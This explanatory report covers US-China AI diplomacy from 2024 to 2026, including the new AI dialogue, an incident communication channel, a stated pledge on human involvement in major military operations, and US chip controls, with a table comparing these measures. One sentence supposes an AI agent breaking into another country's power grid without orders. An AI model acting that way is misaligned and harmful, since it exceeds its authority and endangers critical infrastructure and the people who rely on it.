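American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but these did not become regular. On 24 September 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

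Xi was then in Washington for a three-day state visit, at the end of which the two governments announced an AI dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese announcement still used "AI".

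The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) saw this and the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

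The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline limits no weapons, but it can keep an accident from looking like an attack. The incident channel could do the same if one country's AI agent broke into the other's power grid without orders. Its value depends on details that were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted then that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It was also unclear whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be serious enough to report.

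In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers could rent computing power.

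When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the wider summit of Pacific countries that day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

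The day after the meeting, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the meeting's clearest result on AI, more specific than Xi's remark and broader than a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in a television interview, and nobody has explained what counts as a major operation or how involved a person would have to be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on safety, which remains unconfirmed.

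It is unclear whether officials held a separate November round of the dialogue or whether the leaders' conversation took its place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri called the dialogue and the channel a good first step. But a channel for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, so he wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

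| Measure | What it is | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Talks | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | A commitment between governments | Nothing; it should allow quick warnings |
| Human involvement in major military operations | A spoken commitment, as Bessent described it | How armed forces use AI, with no published means of checking |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by companies | Little directly; it adds safety teams and outside auditors |
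| California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026 | A legal duty on companies | Secrecy; large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| US controls on AI chips | A legal limit | China's access to computing power |

The chip controls are the only measure in the table that directly restricts how much computing power a country can use to build more capable AI, and one rival imposed them on the other. Washington could make a mutual limit easier to negotiate by offering to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, but the controls could also persuade Chinese leaders that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new restrictions among the main threats to the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of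 large economies.
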